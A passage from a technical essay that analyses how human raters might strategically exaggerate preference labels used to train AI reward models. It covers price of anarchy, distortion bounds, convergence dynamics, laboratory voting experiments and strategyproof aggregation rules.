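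A larger pool doesn't necessarily have a higher ratio. A hundred raters, ten with an own share of 0.9 and ninety with an own share of 1, have a ratio of 10, the same as in the ten-rater example. A high ratio requires a small group of mild dissenters in a pool that is otherwise nearly certain, where the honest error is tiny. The loss from strategic labels in the ten-rater example is only 0.0081 per rater. Strategic target raters can move the average by at most 0.25, so they can add at most 0.0625 per rater to the squared error. The earlier pool of one indifferent rater and one who always chooses B reaches this limit, but its ratio is only 2.

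The loss looks more serious when measured by the reward gap. In the ten-rater example, the fitted gap falls from 4.60 to 2.20. If the original model gives both responses equally often and β is 1, the trained model gives B 10% of the time instead of 1%. This tenfold increase barely affects the squared error, but it matters if B is a dangerous answer.

More ordinary pools have much lower ratios. If a large pool's own shares are spread evenly between a and 1, the equilibrium average is 1/(2 − a) and the price of anarchy is 1 + 3a²/(2 − a)².

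| Lowest own share, a | Honest average | Equilibrium average | Ratio to honest pooling | Added squared error per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.650 | 0.588 | 1.09 | 0.0038 |
| 0.6 | 0.800 | 0.714 | 1.55 | 0.0073 |
| 0.9 | 0.950 | 0.909 | 3.01 | 0.0017 |

The ratio rises towards 4 as the raters come closer to agreeing that A is better. The added error eventually shrinks, though, because strategic raters have less disagreement to exploit.

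### Squared error when comparisons are linked

When each participant cares about a different part of the fit, the ratio has no upper limit. Hossain and Shah show this with four participants in a least-squares regression on one feature. Their feature values are 0, (1 − ε)/2, (1 + ε)/2 and 1, so the middle two are very close together when ε is small. In equilibrium the four report 0, 1, 0 and 1. Hossain and Shah choose the true values so that the two in the middle get exactly the fitted values they want. The price of anarchy, relative to honest least squares, is

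1 + 1/ε².

With ε = 0.1, this is 101.

| Feature | True value | Equilibrium report | Equilibrium fit | Honest fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.054 | 0.001 |
| 0.45 | 0.455 | 1 | 0.455 | 0.450 |
| 0.55 | 0.545 | 0 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.946 | 0.999 |

The two middle participants pull the fitted line in opposite directions, which flattens it. They lose nothing by this, but the fit moves away from the true values at both ends. The ratio is the same whether the outer two participants are strategic or honest, because their honest reports are already 0 and 1.

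The loss is again small, with a total squared error of 0.0059 in equilibrium and 0.00006 under honest reports. Hossain and Shah's formulas imply that as ε shrinks, the equilibrium error falls roughly as ε²/2 and the honest error as ε⁴/2, so the ratio of equilibrium error to honest error grows without bound even as the loss approaches zero.

They also prove that for any non-constant convex penalty, the ratio is unbounded if the penalty is heavy enough. We learn little about strategic behaviour from this result, because the ratio would be infinite even with honest participants. In the proof, the true values lie exactly on a plane, which the unpenalised benchmark recovers without error, but a heavy enough penalty prevents the fit from reaching that plane whatever anyone reports. They leave open whether a light penalty keeps the ratio bounded.

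These theorems concern least squares and don't automatically carry over to Bradley–Terry fits with linked comparisons. In the earlier example, three target raters each label a different pair and want gaps of 2, 1 and 1 around a cycle. Their strategic labels make all the scores equal. The total squared error in shares is 0.252 in equilibrium and 0.238 under honest pooling, a ratio of 1.06. Exaggeration adds little error here because no set of scores could satisfy all three raters.

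Hossain and Shah's experiments suggest that the loss is moderate when the data are less contrived. They generated 1,000 random data sets for each setting and computed the average ratio of the error at equilibrium to the error of least squares with honest reports. By default, there were 100 participants, all strategic, and six features. The ratio fell quickly as they added participants, whereas the worst case on a single pair grows with the number of participants. The ratio rose with the number of features until there were as many features as participants. At that point it drops to 1, because the fit can match every true value.

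The experiments also used two sets of real housing data, treating each recorded value as one participant's private value. The California data have about 2,000 participants and nine features. When 10% of the participants were strategic, the mean squared error rose by 27%, and when all of them were, it doubled. (The text cites the wrong figure number for these results, but the matching plot is the one for California.) The effect was milder in the other data set, which covers real estate and has about 400 participants and seven features. The strategic behaviour was simulated in both cases, so the results show how much equilibrium reports would increase the error on realistic data, but not how people behave.

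### Mean reward with two responses

Adding the same number to all of a rater's rewards doesn't change her choices, so mean reward has no natural zero, and a ratio of mean rewards depends on how the scale is set. A common convention is to make each rater's rewards non-negative and sum to 1. With two options, A and B, a rater who values A at 0.7 then values B at 0.3.

Suppose the model always gives the top-scoring response. On a single pair, strategic labels of either kind put the majority's favourite first. If the majority prefers A, at least half of the raters value A at 0.5 or more, so A's mean reward is at least 0.25 and B's is at most 0.75. The better response therefore has at most three times the mean reward of the one the model gives. The ratio approaches 3 when just over half of the raters barely prefer A and the rest value only B.

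Honest labels have a milder worst case. Suppose a rater's reward gap is proportional to the difference between their values for A and B, and is 4 for a rater who values A at 1 and B at 0. Honest pooling then has a worst ratio of about 1.41 against the same benchmark, the better of the two responses. This occurs when 60% of the raters value A at 0.69 and the other 40% value only B. When barely half of the raters lean towards A and the others strongly prefer B, honest labels favour B, whereas strategic labels don't reflect how weak the majority's preference is.

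Gentler training limits the welfare loss. If the original model gives both responses equally often and β is 1, the trained model gives A with a probability equal to its pooled share. With policy raters, the better response then has at most about 1.52 times the welfare of the trained model. This worst case occurs when about 59% of the raters very slightly prefer A and the rest value only B. The model still gives B, the better response, 41% of the time, which recovers some of the lost reward.

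The figure of 3 depends heavily on rewards summing to 1. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) notes that with no assumptions about utilities, no deterministic voting rule can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best mean utility. For example, 49% of raters might value A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 51% value A at 0 and B at 0.01. Strategic labels would then put B first, although A's mean reward is 96 times as high.

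#### When strategic labels raise mean reward

When policy raters label strategically instead of honestly, each supporter of A raises her share of labels for A from p_i to 1, a gain of 1 − p_i for A. Each supporter of B lowers hers from p_i to 0, a loss of p_i. A's pooled share therefore rises if the total gain from its supporters exceeds the total loss from B's. Strategic labelling thus favours the side with more, or more hesitant, supporters, and it raises mean reward when that side also has the better response.

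Strategic labelling raises welfare in a pool of five raters with true reward gaps of 6, 0.1, 0.1, −1.5 and −1.5. The mean gap is 0.64 in favour of A, but honest labels slightly favour B, because the first rater's gap of 6 counts for little more than a gap of 3 would. The two raters who slightly prefer A can greatly exaggerate their preference, and strategic labels put A ahead. The results below assume that the original model gives both responses equally often and that β is 10.

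| Labels | Fitted gap | How often the model gives A | Mean reward above always giving B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | −0.07 | 33% | 0.21 |
| Target raters | 0.10 | 73% | 0.47 |
| Policy raters | 0.41 | 98% | 0.63 |

The best possible value in the last column is 0.64. Policy raters lose almost none of that, while honest raters lose two-thirds. A difference in mean reward doesn't depend on where each rater's scale starts, but it does require the raters' units to be comparable.

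The same mechanism can lower welfare, because the hesitant side also wins when it prefers the worse response. In the earlier pool with four raters at a share of 0.6 and one at 0.05, B is better by 0.26 in mean reward. At β = 10, the policy gives A 40% of the time with honest labels and almost always with the labels of policy raters, which lowers mean reward by 0.16.

On a single pair, strategic labels can improve the ranking only if honest pooling picks the worse response. That requires some strong preferences or a near-tie. For gaps between −1 and 1, the curve σ is almost a straight line, so averaging probabilities is nearly the same as averaging rewards. If every rater's gap is in this range, honest pooling can pick the worse response only when the total gaps on the two sides are within about 8% of each other. So when preferences are mild, honest labels are hard to improve on, and strategic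 labels can do a good deal worse if the majority prefers the worse response.

### What honest noise guarantees with many responses

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how close honest labels come to the best mean reward. Each rater has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response, and these utilities need not sum to 1. The reward gap between two responses is s times the difference in utility. (The paper calls this factor β, which we already use for the strength of training.) The distortion of a method is the best achievable mean utility divided by the mean utility of the trained model, in the worst case over all populations. All raters are honest, so distortion measures the loss that occurs without strategic behaviour.

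Some loss is unavoidable. If each rater labels only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)),

at least when there are many responses. At s = 10 this is about 5. The factor comes from the shape of σ, whose slope is 1/4 at zero and much lower, on average, between 0 and s. A faint preference therefore changes the win rate by more, relative to its size, than a strong one does, and the formula is the ratio of these two slopes.

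The proof uses a population in which the labels carry no information about which response is best. Suppose s = 10 and 4.8% of the raters value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0. The remaining raters value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.01. Every response wins half of its comparisons against every other, because the minority's strong preference offsets the majority's weak one. The special response has a mean utility of 0.048 and each of the others has 0.0095, but no method can identify the special response from the labels.

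Hard training on the pooled fit picks the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues bound this winner's distortion by the square of the formula above, or about 25 at s = 10. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) lowers the bound to twice the formula, or about 10, for raters whose choices follow the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings. This upper bound cannot be lowered much further, because the lower bound for Borda count approaches s as s grows. The paper proves the same upper bound for Copeland's rule, which applies when a developer keeps only the majority's choice on each pair.

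None of these guarantees holds when raters always mark the response they prefer. Such a rater labels like an honest rater with an infinite s, because σ(s·d) approaches 1 as s grows for any positive difference d, however small. Her utilities haven't changed, but her labels no longer distinguish a faint preference from a strong one. The bounds grow without limit as s grows, and Gölz and colleagues note that with noise-free choices the distortion of Borda count is infinite. In the example of 49% and 51% above, honest labels at s = 10 would give A, the better response, 73% of the wins and rank it first. Honest pooling stays within a bounded factor of the best outcome because nearly indifferent raters sometimes mark the response they like less.

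#### A case in which honest labels do worse

The guarantee for honest pooling fails when the developer limits how far training may move the model from the original. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion, measured against the best model within the same limit, can then grow exponentially in s. It can be unbounded even at a fixed s if the developer's choices of the two responses in a comparison are correlated.

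The construction has three responses. Suppose that s = 10 and nearly all raters value A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1, while one rater in 5,000 values only B. Almost all comparisons involve C, and both A and B almost always lose to it. B loses slightly less often because of its few supporters, so it gets a higher score than A. The original model almost never gives C, and the limit on training keeps it that way, which leaves A and B. The trained model gives B, with a mean utility of 0.0002, instead of A, with a mean utility of 0.1.

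Strategic policy raters can avoid this mistake. The φ condition compares what an extra win for each response is worth to a rater, and it implies that she ranks a response the model almost never gives in the middle. Almost everyone would then mark A over C and C over B. If the pool is large and C is rare enough in the original model, these labels form an equilibrium, and A gets by far the highest score. Honest raters use their labels to report how good C is, which doesn't help them if the model can't give it.

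Gölz and colleagues recommend a different method, Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to do well in comparisons against any permitted rival instead of fitting scores. With honest raters, its distortion never exceeds the formula for the unavoidable loss, even with a limit on training. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that this guarantee covers the average user, not particular groups.

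### Strategic Borda voting in simulations

With three or more responses, raters may also mark the response they like less, which can restore some of the information that extreme labels remove. Lehtinen tested the effect on welfare by simulating 2,000 Borda elections for each set of assumptions, each with three candidates and 201 voters. He counted how often the candidate with the highest total utility won, first with sincere ballots and then with voters who misreported when they expected to gain enough from it.

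Strategic voting made the best candidate win more often under nearly all assumptions. The exception was when voters misreported for even the slightest expected gain and the strength of their preferences was almost unrelated to how they ranked the candidates. With so low a threshold, about 60% of voters misreported. Lehtinen considers a higher threshold more realistic, and with it 10–12% misreported. The reliability of voters' information made less difference than he had expected.

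He attributes this to strategic votes partly cancelling out, with the rest favouring candidates who have strong support. A candidate whom many voters find nearly as good as their favourite gains many strategic votes and loses few. The benefit was largest when some candidates were widely liked as second choices and others were widely disliked. It was smallest when voters, on average, valued their second choice about halfway between their best and worst.

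When Lehtinen let voters misreport only by compromising, welfare rose whatever the pattern of preferences, but when he allowed only burying, it rose only if strength of preference was strongly related to how voters ranked the candidates. In *A Welfarist Critique of Social Choice Theory*, Lehtinen (2015) reports that strategic voting makes the candidate with the highest total utility win more often under all the common voting rules he had studied.

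Strategic voting also made Borda count less likely to elect the Condorcet winner, the candidate who beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. Someone who rejects comparisons of utility between people could therefore read these simulations as evidence of harm. Lehtinen replies that if strength of preference affects how people vote, it should also count when we judge the result. He also found the welfare gain under various ways of comparing voters' utilities.

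Lehtinen's simulations don't show that strategic labels are better than honest ones, because his benchmark is sincere rankings. A sincere Borda ballot omits strength of preference, as do extreme labels that keep the rater's true order. Honest Bradley–Terry labels include it, since a rater with a faint preference marks the other response almost half the time. Strategic raters remove this information by exaggerating, then restore part of it by misordering responses. The simulations measure only the effect of misordering, and their outcomes are not equilibria.

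Even when burying backfires, the welfare loss can be small. In the earlier election with Orange, Green and Blue, participants earned $1.06 on average if Orange or Green won and $0.99 if Blue won. In the labelling version with β = 20, some raters bury their second choice in equilibrium, and the model gives Blue 6% of the time instead of almost never. The average payoff is less than half a cent lower than if everyone labelled in true order, because Blue is only slightly worse on average than Orange or Green.

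### One strategic rater and an irrelevant feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues give the worst example, in which one strategic rater destroys nearly all the welfare. They study an existing method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, which estimates a separate reward function for each rater and chooses the policy with the highest total estimated reward, allowing for uncertainty. A rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response, and the method accepts any weights up to a fixed overall size.

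Here is a version with eleven raters and a maximum size of 1. Response A has a value of almost 1 on the first feature and 0 on the others. Response B has 0 on the first feature, 0.01 on the second and almost 1 on the third, which no rater cares about. Ten raters care only about the first feature, with a weight of 0.1 each, so A is worth about 1 to them in total. The eleventh cares only about the second, with a weight of 1, so B is worth 0.01 to her and A is worth nothing.

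With honest labels, the method picks A. Suppose the eleventh rater labels as though she cared only about the third feature, with a weight of 1. B then appears to be worth slightly more to her than A is worth to the other ten together, so the method picks B. Total reward falls from about 1 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues can bring the loss as close as they like to the largest possible one by shrinking B's value on the second feature.

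The welfare loss here comes from one strategic rater facing ten honest raters who each care only a little. The outcome would not be an equilibrium if all eleven were strategic, because the other ten could also exaggerate, from 0.1 up to 1, and A would win again if even one of them did.

Unlike the pooled fit, the method estimates each rater's rewards separately and adds them up, so a rater who claims a tenfold stronger preference gets ten times the influence. In a pooled fit, no rater can move the average share by more than her portion of the labels. Suppose all raters compare A with B equally often and the honest ones all have the same reward gap in favour of A. Then one strategic rater among eleven can put B first only if that gap is below 0.20, and one among 1,001 only if it is below 0.002.

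In the example itself, the ten honest raters have a gap of only 0.1, so the pooled fit doesn't prevent the reversal. The strategic rater marks B every time, and A's share drops from 0.52 to 0.48. The loss in total reward depends on how the model is trained. If it always gives the top-scoring response, total reward again falls from about 1 to 0.01. If its probability of giving A equals A's pooled share, total reward falls only from 0.53 to 0.48.

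## Whether raters would reach the equilibrium

Eve, whose own share is 0.6, would report her equilibrium value of 0.8 from the start only if she could predict that Dana would report 0 and Fay would report 1. More likely, all three would start with honest labels, see what the reward model has learned, and adjust. Whether this leads them to the equilibrium depends a good deal on timing.

### When raters revise one at a time

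Suppose the developer refits the model after every change, and one rater at a time switches to her best reply. Starting from honest labels, which average 0.683, Dana cuts her report to 0, Fay raises hers to 1, and Eve answers with 0.8, after which nobody wants to move again. If Eve goes first, she understates her preference with a report of 0.35, then has to revise it to 0.6 and again to 0.8 as Dana and Fay move to the extremes.

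Wu and colleagues point out that this process always converges in their influencers game, because every revision lowers the potential function. It also converges for target raters on a single pair, because their best replies are the same. Under averaging, best replies lead to an equilibrium from any starting point and in any order, as long as everyone keeps getting a turn.

Hossain and Shah argue informally that a finite number of revisions can be enough to reach the equilibrium. In their argument, only the strategic raters with the lowest and highest own shares revise, taking turns. To move the average by some amount, a rater must change her report by n times that amount. Once the average lies between the two raters' own shares, each revision moves it to the reviser's own share, and the other rater must then change her report by n times the distance between the shares. Their reports keep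 moving in opposite directions and must stay between 0 and 1, so one of them eventually reaches 0 or 1. That rater never revises again, and the same reasoning applies to the raters who remain.

Raters who nearly agree can need many revisions to reach the equilibrium. Two raters with own shares of 0.50 and 0.51 need 51 revisions to get there from honest labels, mostly in steps of 0.02, and they finish at 0 and 1. The average stays between 0.50 and 0.51 throughout, so the fitted gap stays between 0 and 0.04. A developer who monitored only the reward model would not notice that the raters had come to contradict each other on every label.

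When comparisons are linked, raters may never exactly reach the equilibrium. Hossain and Shah prove this with the four-participant regression that gave a price of anarchy of 101. The two participants in the middle start from honest reports of 0.455 and 0.545, and their equilibrium reports are 1 and 0. Whenever the first raises her report, the fitted value for the second also rises, so the second lowers her report. The formula for the fit implies that after each revision, the participant who revised is 96% as far from her equilibrium report as the other is from hers. They need about 100 revisions to get within 0.01 of the equilibrium, and no finite number gets them there exactly.

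The raters can stop much earlier if their labels are coarse. If they can report only multiples of 0.02, as with 50 labels each, they stop after 16 revisions at 0.76 and 0.24, because another step would leave either of them worse off. The fitted value at the low end of the line is then about 0.03, roughly halfway between 0.001 under honest reporting and 0.054 at equilibrium. On a single pair, limiting the number of labels has almost no effect on the outcome.

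Hossain and Shah regard their example as a worst case. In their simulations, best replies led to an equilibrium every time, though larger pools needed more revisions.

Policy raters on a single pair have nothing to adjust, but with three responses they may never settle. Gail and Iris's game over refusals has no pure equilibrium. If they take turns revising their reports, they cycle forever, because Gail copies any extreme report Iris makes and Iris then switches to the opposite one.

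### When everyone revises at once

Developers are more likely to collect labels in batches, retraining the model between them. All the raters then respond to the same model, and each may assume that the others will repeat their last labels. Three raters who all want a share of 0.5 can then swing back and forth between extreme reports. If they all reported 0 last time, each would need to report 1.5 to reach 0.5, so all three report 1, the maximum. Next time, each wants to bring the average back down, so all three report 0. With a penalty of λ = 0.01, the fitted gap alternates between −3.9 and 3.9, although every rater wants it to be 0.

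Honest labels would have satisfied all three raters, but a small departure from honesty starts the swings. If they all report 0.51, their next reports are 0.48, 0.54, 0.42, 0.66 and 0.18, and after that they alternate between 1 and 0. Each rater tries to correct the whole error herself, so together they correct it three times over and leave an error twice as large in the opposite direction.

Disagreement among raters can help their labels converge. If Dana, Eve and Fay start from honest labels and all revise simultaneously, their average goes from 0.683 to 0.45, 0.65, 0.55 and then 0.6, where it stays. Dana soon stays at 0 and Fay at 1, so only Eve continues to adjust.

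In a large pool, the average of each batch is the fraction of raters whose own shares exceed the previous average. Suppose own shares range evenly from 0.6 to 1, so the equilibrium is 0.714. Honest labels average 0.8. Half the raters want less than that and report 0, so the next average is 0.5. Everyone wants more than 0.5, so the next average is 1, and after that the average alternates between 0 and 1. Small swings grow whenever each percentage point near the equilibrium contains more than 1% of the raters, and here each contains 2.5%.

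A developer can damp the swings by refitting the model to all the labels collected so far. With batches of equal size, the overall average in this example goes from 0.8 to 0.65, 0.725, 0.716 and 0.715. The swings also die out if few enough raters respond to each new model, in this example fewer than about 57%. Raters who noticed the pattern would presumably stop assuming that everyone else will keep labelling as before.

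### Two simulated raters and a Bradley–Terry fit

Wu and colleagues simulated the one-at-a-time process on a Bradley–Terry model with two raters. Responses are points on a line, and a rater's reward is higher the closer a response is to her ideal point, which is −0.1 for rater 1 and 0.3 for rater 2. Each rater labels 10,000 random pairs of responses from between −10 and 10, with the usual Bradley–Terry noise. She can misreport by labelling as though her ideal point were somewhere else between −1 and 1. The learner then fits a single ideal point to all 20,000 labels by maximum likelihood, and each rater wants it to match her true ideal point.

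| Step | Rater 1's report | Rater 2's report | Fitted point | Average of the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest labels | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.103 | 0.1 |
| Rater 1 revises | −0.536 | 0.3 | −0.101 | −0.118 |
| Rater 2 revises | −0.536 | 1 | 0.209 | 0.232 |
| Rater 1 revises | −1 | 1 | 0.024 | 0 |

Rater 1 finds her first reply by binary search. At each step she relabels her pairs with a different ideal point and refits the model, and after six steps the fitted point is almost exactly −0.1. Rater 2 then shifts their labels as far as the rules allow, but the fitted point still falls short of 0.3. Once rater 1 has done the same in the other direction, neither can improve any further.

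The theory of averaging predicts these final reports, because the two targets lie on opposite sides of 0, the middle of the permitted range. It also predicts a fitted point of 0, and the experiment gave 0.024. The fit is so close to a plain average because the responses and the two reports are symmetric around 0, so with unlimited labels the fitted point would be exactly 0. With 20,000 labels from raters this far apart, chance typically moves that point by about 0.02, which is enough to explain the difference.

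Rater 1 gains from this and rater 2 loses. The fitted point is 0.124 from rater 1's ideal point, down from 0.203 under honest labels, and 0.276 from rater 2's, up from 0.197. The total squared distance rises by 14%. Rater 2 would be better off if both were honest, but can't make that happen alone.

The set-up suits the averaging theory well, because one number describes each rater and another describes the reward model. A model that scores every response separately would be a harder test. The raters also know a lot, since rater 1 sees all of rater 2's labels and can rerun the developer's fit as often as necessary.

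### What a rater has to know

How much a rater needs to know depends on what she wants. A policy rater doesn't need to know what other raters think, even with three or more responses, because she can use the model to estimate how often it gives each response. She would still need to know which pairs the developer compares.

A target rater needs to know the total of the other reports. As Wu and colleagues note, she doesn't need to know what the other raters want, and she can work out the total if the developer publishes the average. Dana multiplies 0.683 by three, subtracts her own 0.5, and gets 1.55 for Eve and Fay together. If the developer doesn't publish the average, a rater would have to infer it from how often the trained model gives each response, and she would also need to know how hard the developer trained the model. In a large pool, she needs to know only whether the model favours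 A more or less than she does. If it favours A more, she should mark B every time.

Renault and Trannoy found that in a large population, voters who can't observe one another's preferences reach nearly the same outcome as voters who can, even though they vote only once. Each voter knows her own target and the probability distributions from which the others' targets are drawn. In equilibrium, she reports 0 if her target is at or below a lower cutoff and 1 if it is at or above an upper cutoff, as in Li and colleagues' version of the game. A voter with a large weight may want to fine-tune the outcome with a report between 0 and 1, but this is rarely worthwhile for a voter with little weight. As the largest weight in the population shrinks towards zero, all the cutoffs converge on a single value, and almost everyone votes 0 or 1.

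Renault and Trannoy suggest that the missing information hardly matters because each voter cares only about the others' combined vote, and in a large population individual surprises cancel out. For the same reason, they expect the result to hold even if voters don't know one another's weights.

These surprises cancel only if the voters' targets are independent, as the theorem assumes. Raters who have read the same guidelines, or who come from the same town, may all lean further towards A than an outsider would expect. The theorem also assumes that voters know how targets are distributed. Raters labelling a new kind of response know little about this distribution, although they could learn it from a published average.

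### When lying is barely worth it

A rater in a large pool gains little by lying, because her labels barely move the pooled share. Suppose a policy rater is one of 1,000 who label equally often, and her own share for A is 0.55, which means a reward gap of 0.2. Suppose also that the trained model gives A with a probability equal to the pooled share. If she marks A every time instead of 55% of the time, that probability rises by 0.00045, which raises her expected reward by 0.00009. She gains more when training optimizes the reward more strongly, up to roughly β times as much if the two responses have nearly equal pooled shares.

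Target raters have just as little to gain. Suppose a rater with own share p measures her loss by squared distance, and everyone else's honest labels put the average at μ, above p. By reporting 0, she gains about

2p(μ − p)/n.

With μ at 0.6 and 1,000 raters, the gain from exaggerating is largest for a rater whose own share is 0.3, half the average, and even that gain is only 0.00018. A rater at 0.05 dislikes the outcome far more but has little room to exaggerate, so she gains 0.00006. A rater at 0.59 has plenty of room, but the outcome is already close to what she wants.

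Honest labeling is therefore nearly an equilibrium in a large pool, meaning that no rater can gain more than a tiny amount by changing her labels. Renault and Trannoy mention a theorem by Ehlers, Peters and Storcken that supports a similar conclusion. When at least five voters choose a point in several dimensions and their payoffs don't change too abruptly, averaging is the only rule that treats voters alike, respects unanimity and satisfies a weakened form of strategyproofness for large votes.

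Even a small drawback to lying can outweigh such a gain. A rater who labels against her own opinion may fail the developer's quality checks or dislike doing it. If every rater would lose more than she gains by lying, honest labelling is an exact equilibrium. If lying has no such drawbacks, raters acting on tiny individual gains can together shift the average by as much as 0.25. So in a large pool, a theory of strategic labelling depends heavily on drawbacks that the models in the previous sections leave out.

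A rater may also care about other users' conversations with the model. Raising the probability of A by 0.00045 changes about 450 answers in every million. A rater who believes that B is harmful may find that worth some effort, and a larger pool of raters doesn't weaken her motive if the number of users grows along with it.

The argument for honesty fails when the model always gives the top-scoring response and the pooled share is close to one half. Suppose the pooled share is 0.4999. The rater with a share of 0.55 can lift it above one half by marking A every time. The model then switches from always giving B to always giving A, and she gains the full 0.2. With a thousand times as many raters, such a close split would be less likely, but a rater who could tip it would gain just as much.

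In practice, a rater can't know the count so precisely. Suppose each of 1,000 raters labels the pair 50 times and all are close to indifferent. If she expects the honest average to be exactly 0.5, exaggerating has about an 8% chance of changing the winner. If she expects it to be 0.51, the chance is a few in a million. A policy that jumps at a tie therefore gives raters a strong reason to lie about pairs they expect to be close, and hardly any reason to lie about the rest.

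### What people do when an average decides

Economists have tested averaging in laboratories by assigning each participant a target and paying them more the closer the outcome is to it. Marchese and Montefiori (2011), in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, had participants vote on the quantity of a public good and implemented the mean vote. Participants did not misreport strongly, and the outcomes fell between those that honest votes and equilibrium votes would have produced.

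*A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible* (De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues, 2018) found more exaggeration. The 168 participants, mostly economics students in Milan, played in groups of 21. Each received a position between 0 and 20 and chose a number in the same range. The outcome was the average of the chosen numbers, and each participant earned 20 points minus the distance between the outcome and her position. In equilibrium, everyone with a position below 10 chooses 0 and everyone with a position above 10 chooses 20.

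Over 25 rounds, participants chose the equilibrium extreme 44% of the time, their own position 8–9% of the time, and something else almost half the time. Counting choices within one unit raises the first two figures to about 49% and 15%. Half of the participants knew that the positions in their group were evenly spread from 0 to 20, but they didn't exaggerate significantly more or less often than the other half. This agrees with Renault and Trannoy's result that information about others' preferences matters little, although 21 people is not a large population.

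Feedback mattered more. In the first five rounds, participants didn't learn the outcome, and only about a quarter of their choices were the extreme ones played in equilibrium. They then kept the same position for five rounds and saw the outcome after each. Among those who didn't know how the positions were spread, that share rose from 30% in the first two of these rounds to 51% in the last two. It dropped when they received new positions and then recovered, so part of what they learned seems to have been what worked from a particular position rather than how the game works.

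The average outcome was close to 10, as the equilibrium predicts. But honest choices would also have averaged about 10, so only the individual choices can show how strategic the participants were.

The exaggeration is more striking because so little money was at stake. A point was worth 15 cents. If a participant expects the others to average 10, she gains about 1 cent by choosing 0 instead of 2 when her position is 2, and about 6 cents by choosing 0 instead of 9 when her position is 9. Yet in the groups that knew how positions were spread, participants near the ends of the scale chose the extreme 58% of the time, compared with 23% for those near the centre. De Sinopoli and colleagues suggest that people near the centre have less to lose by not exaggerating. That is true only if they are unsure where the others' average will fall, and so which way to pull. Participants may also find it easier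 to turn a 2 into a 0 than to turn a 9 into a 0.

People who will exaggerate for a cent don't behave as the argument about small costs predicts. But a rater who marks the worse response as better is saying something she believes to be false, whereas a participant who chose 0 was not, because the experimenters kept their instructions neutral and asked only for a number.

#### Three projects and five voters

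*Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) comes closer to a reward model with several responses. In groups of five, 120 participants each proposed how to divide 100 units of money among three projects. The outcome was the mean of the five proposals in half the groups, and the median for each project, scaled to fit the budget, in the rest. Each participant had an ideal division and earned more the closer the outcome was to it.

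With three projects, averaging can have several equilibria, because Puppe and Rollmann measure distance by the total amount of money out of place instead of by squared distance. They therefore compared proposals with the most obvious equilibrium, in which most participants propose giving everything to one project. Under averaging, 36% of proposals matched it exactly and 49% came within 10%. When participants didn't know one another's ideals, the share of honest proposals fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth.

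Participants seem to have reached these proposals by adjusting. After the first round, 47% of proposals were best replies to the others' proposals in the previous round. Under one set of preferences, equilibrium required two of the five participants to put everything into a project other than their favorite. Only 11% of proposals matched the equilibrium there, but 28% were still best replies to the previous round. This is the simultaneous revision described earlier, with about half of participants revising at a time.

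Even so, groups reached the equilibrium outcome in only 3% of rounds under the mean, because one stray proposal among five is enough to miss it. Participants earned an average of 33 currency units per round under the mean and 39 under the median, although Puppe and Rollmann had chosen preferences for which the two rules have the same equilibrium outcome. The difference therefore comes from how people played. Greater honesty under the median can't fully explain it, because only 19% of proposals under that rule were honest, and many participants misreported without affecting the result.

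In a laboratory experiment with the Borda count, in which voters rank candidates, participants misreported their preferences significantly more often when they knew how the others had voted than when they knew only the others' preferences.

#### From the laboratory to labelling

People appear to be less strategic outside the laboratory. *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2022) reports a field experiment in which people voted on how to divide a budget between two public projects, with either the mean or the median of the votes setting the division. There was much less strategic behaviour than in laboratory studies.

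None of these experiments involved people labelling AI responses, and most of the differences between the two settings make honest labelling more likely. Laboratory participants earn money according to the outcome and usually see it within minutes. A paid rater earns the same whatever the model learns, may never use it, and rarely finds out how her labels affected it. If her pay depends on agreeing with other raters, she has a reason to guess the most common label rather than pull the model towards her own view. Volunteers and activists who rate responses because they care about a topic are closer to the theory's target and policy raters.

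The rounds without feedback in Milan are probably the best laboratory guide to a rater's situation, and there about a quarter of the choices were fully strategic. A quarter is enough to matter. Suppose again that own shares in a large pool range evenly from 0.6 to 1, and that a random quarter of the raters are strategic while the rest are honest. The strategic raters' equilibrium condition becomes

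x = 0.75 · 0.8 + 0.25 · (the fraction of raters whose own share exceeds x),

which gives an average of 0.754, between the honest 0.8 and the fully strategic 0.714. The fitted gap falls from 1.39 to 1.12, more than half of the way to the 0.92 that it would reach if everyone were strategic. With 44% strategic raters, the rate over the whole Milan experiment, it falls to 1.03.

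## How other aggregation rules change the equilibrium

For target raters on a single pair, a developer can remove the incentive to exaggerate by using the generalised median, but the median returns the same reward gap as the raters' exaggerated labels did. Hossain and Shah prove that the same equivalence holds in a much wider class of games.

### Honest reports with the same outcome

Their theorem gives a strategyproof procedure in which the developer asks the raters for their targets, works out the equilibrium that raters with those targets would reach, and uses its outcome. The theorem applies to any learner that turns reports between 0 and 1 into an outcome for each rater, provided that each rater's outcome rises continuously with her own report and that all pure equilibria have the same outcome, no matter which raters are honest and which are strategic.

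Eve can't gain by lying to the developer about her target. Suppose Dana and Fay state targets of 0.5 and 0.95, and Eve's report in the averaging game is fixed at some number. Dana and Fay then settle into an equilibrium around it. As Eve's fixed report goes from 0 to 1, the resulting average ranges from 0.5 to 0.667. If she tells the developer her true target, 0.6, the average is 0.6. If she claims 0.9, it is 0.667, and if she claims 0.1, it is 0.5. If her target were outside the range, telling the truth would give her the nearer end. A lie can only move the average to another point in the same range.

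In general, uniqueness of the equilibrium guarantees that the range has this form. If a stuck report of 0 led to a higher outcome than a stuck report of 1, there would be two equilibria whenever a rater's target lay between the two outcomes. In one she would report 0 because the outcome was too high, and in the other 1 because it was too low. Hossain and Shah use a similar argument to rule out gaps in the range and outcomes beyond its ends.

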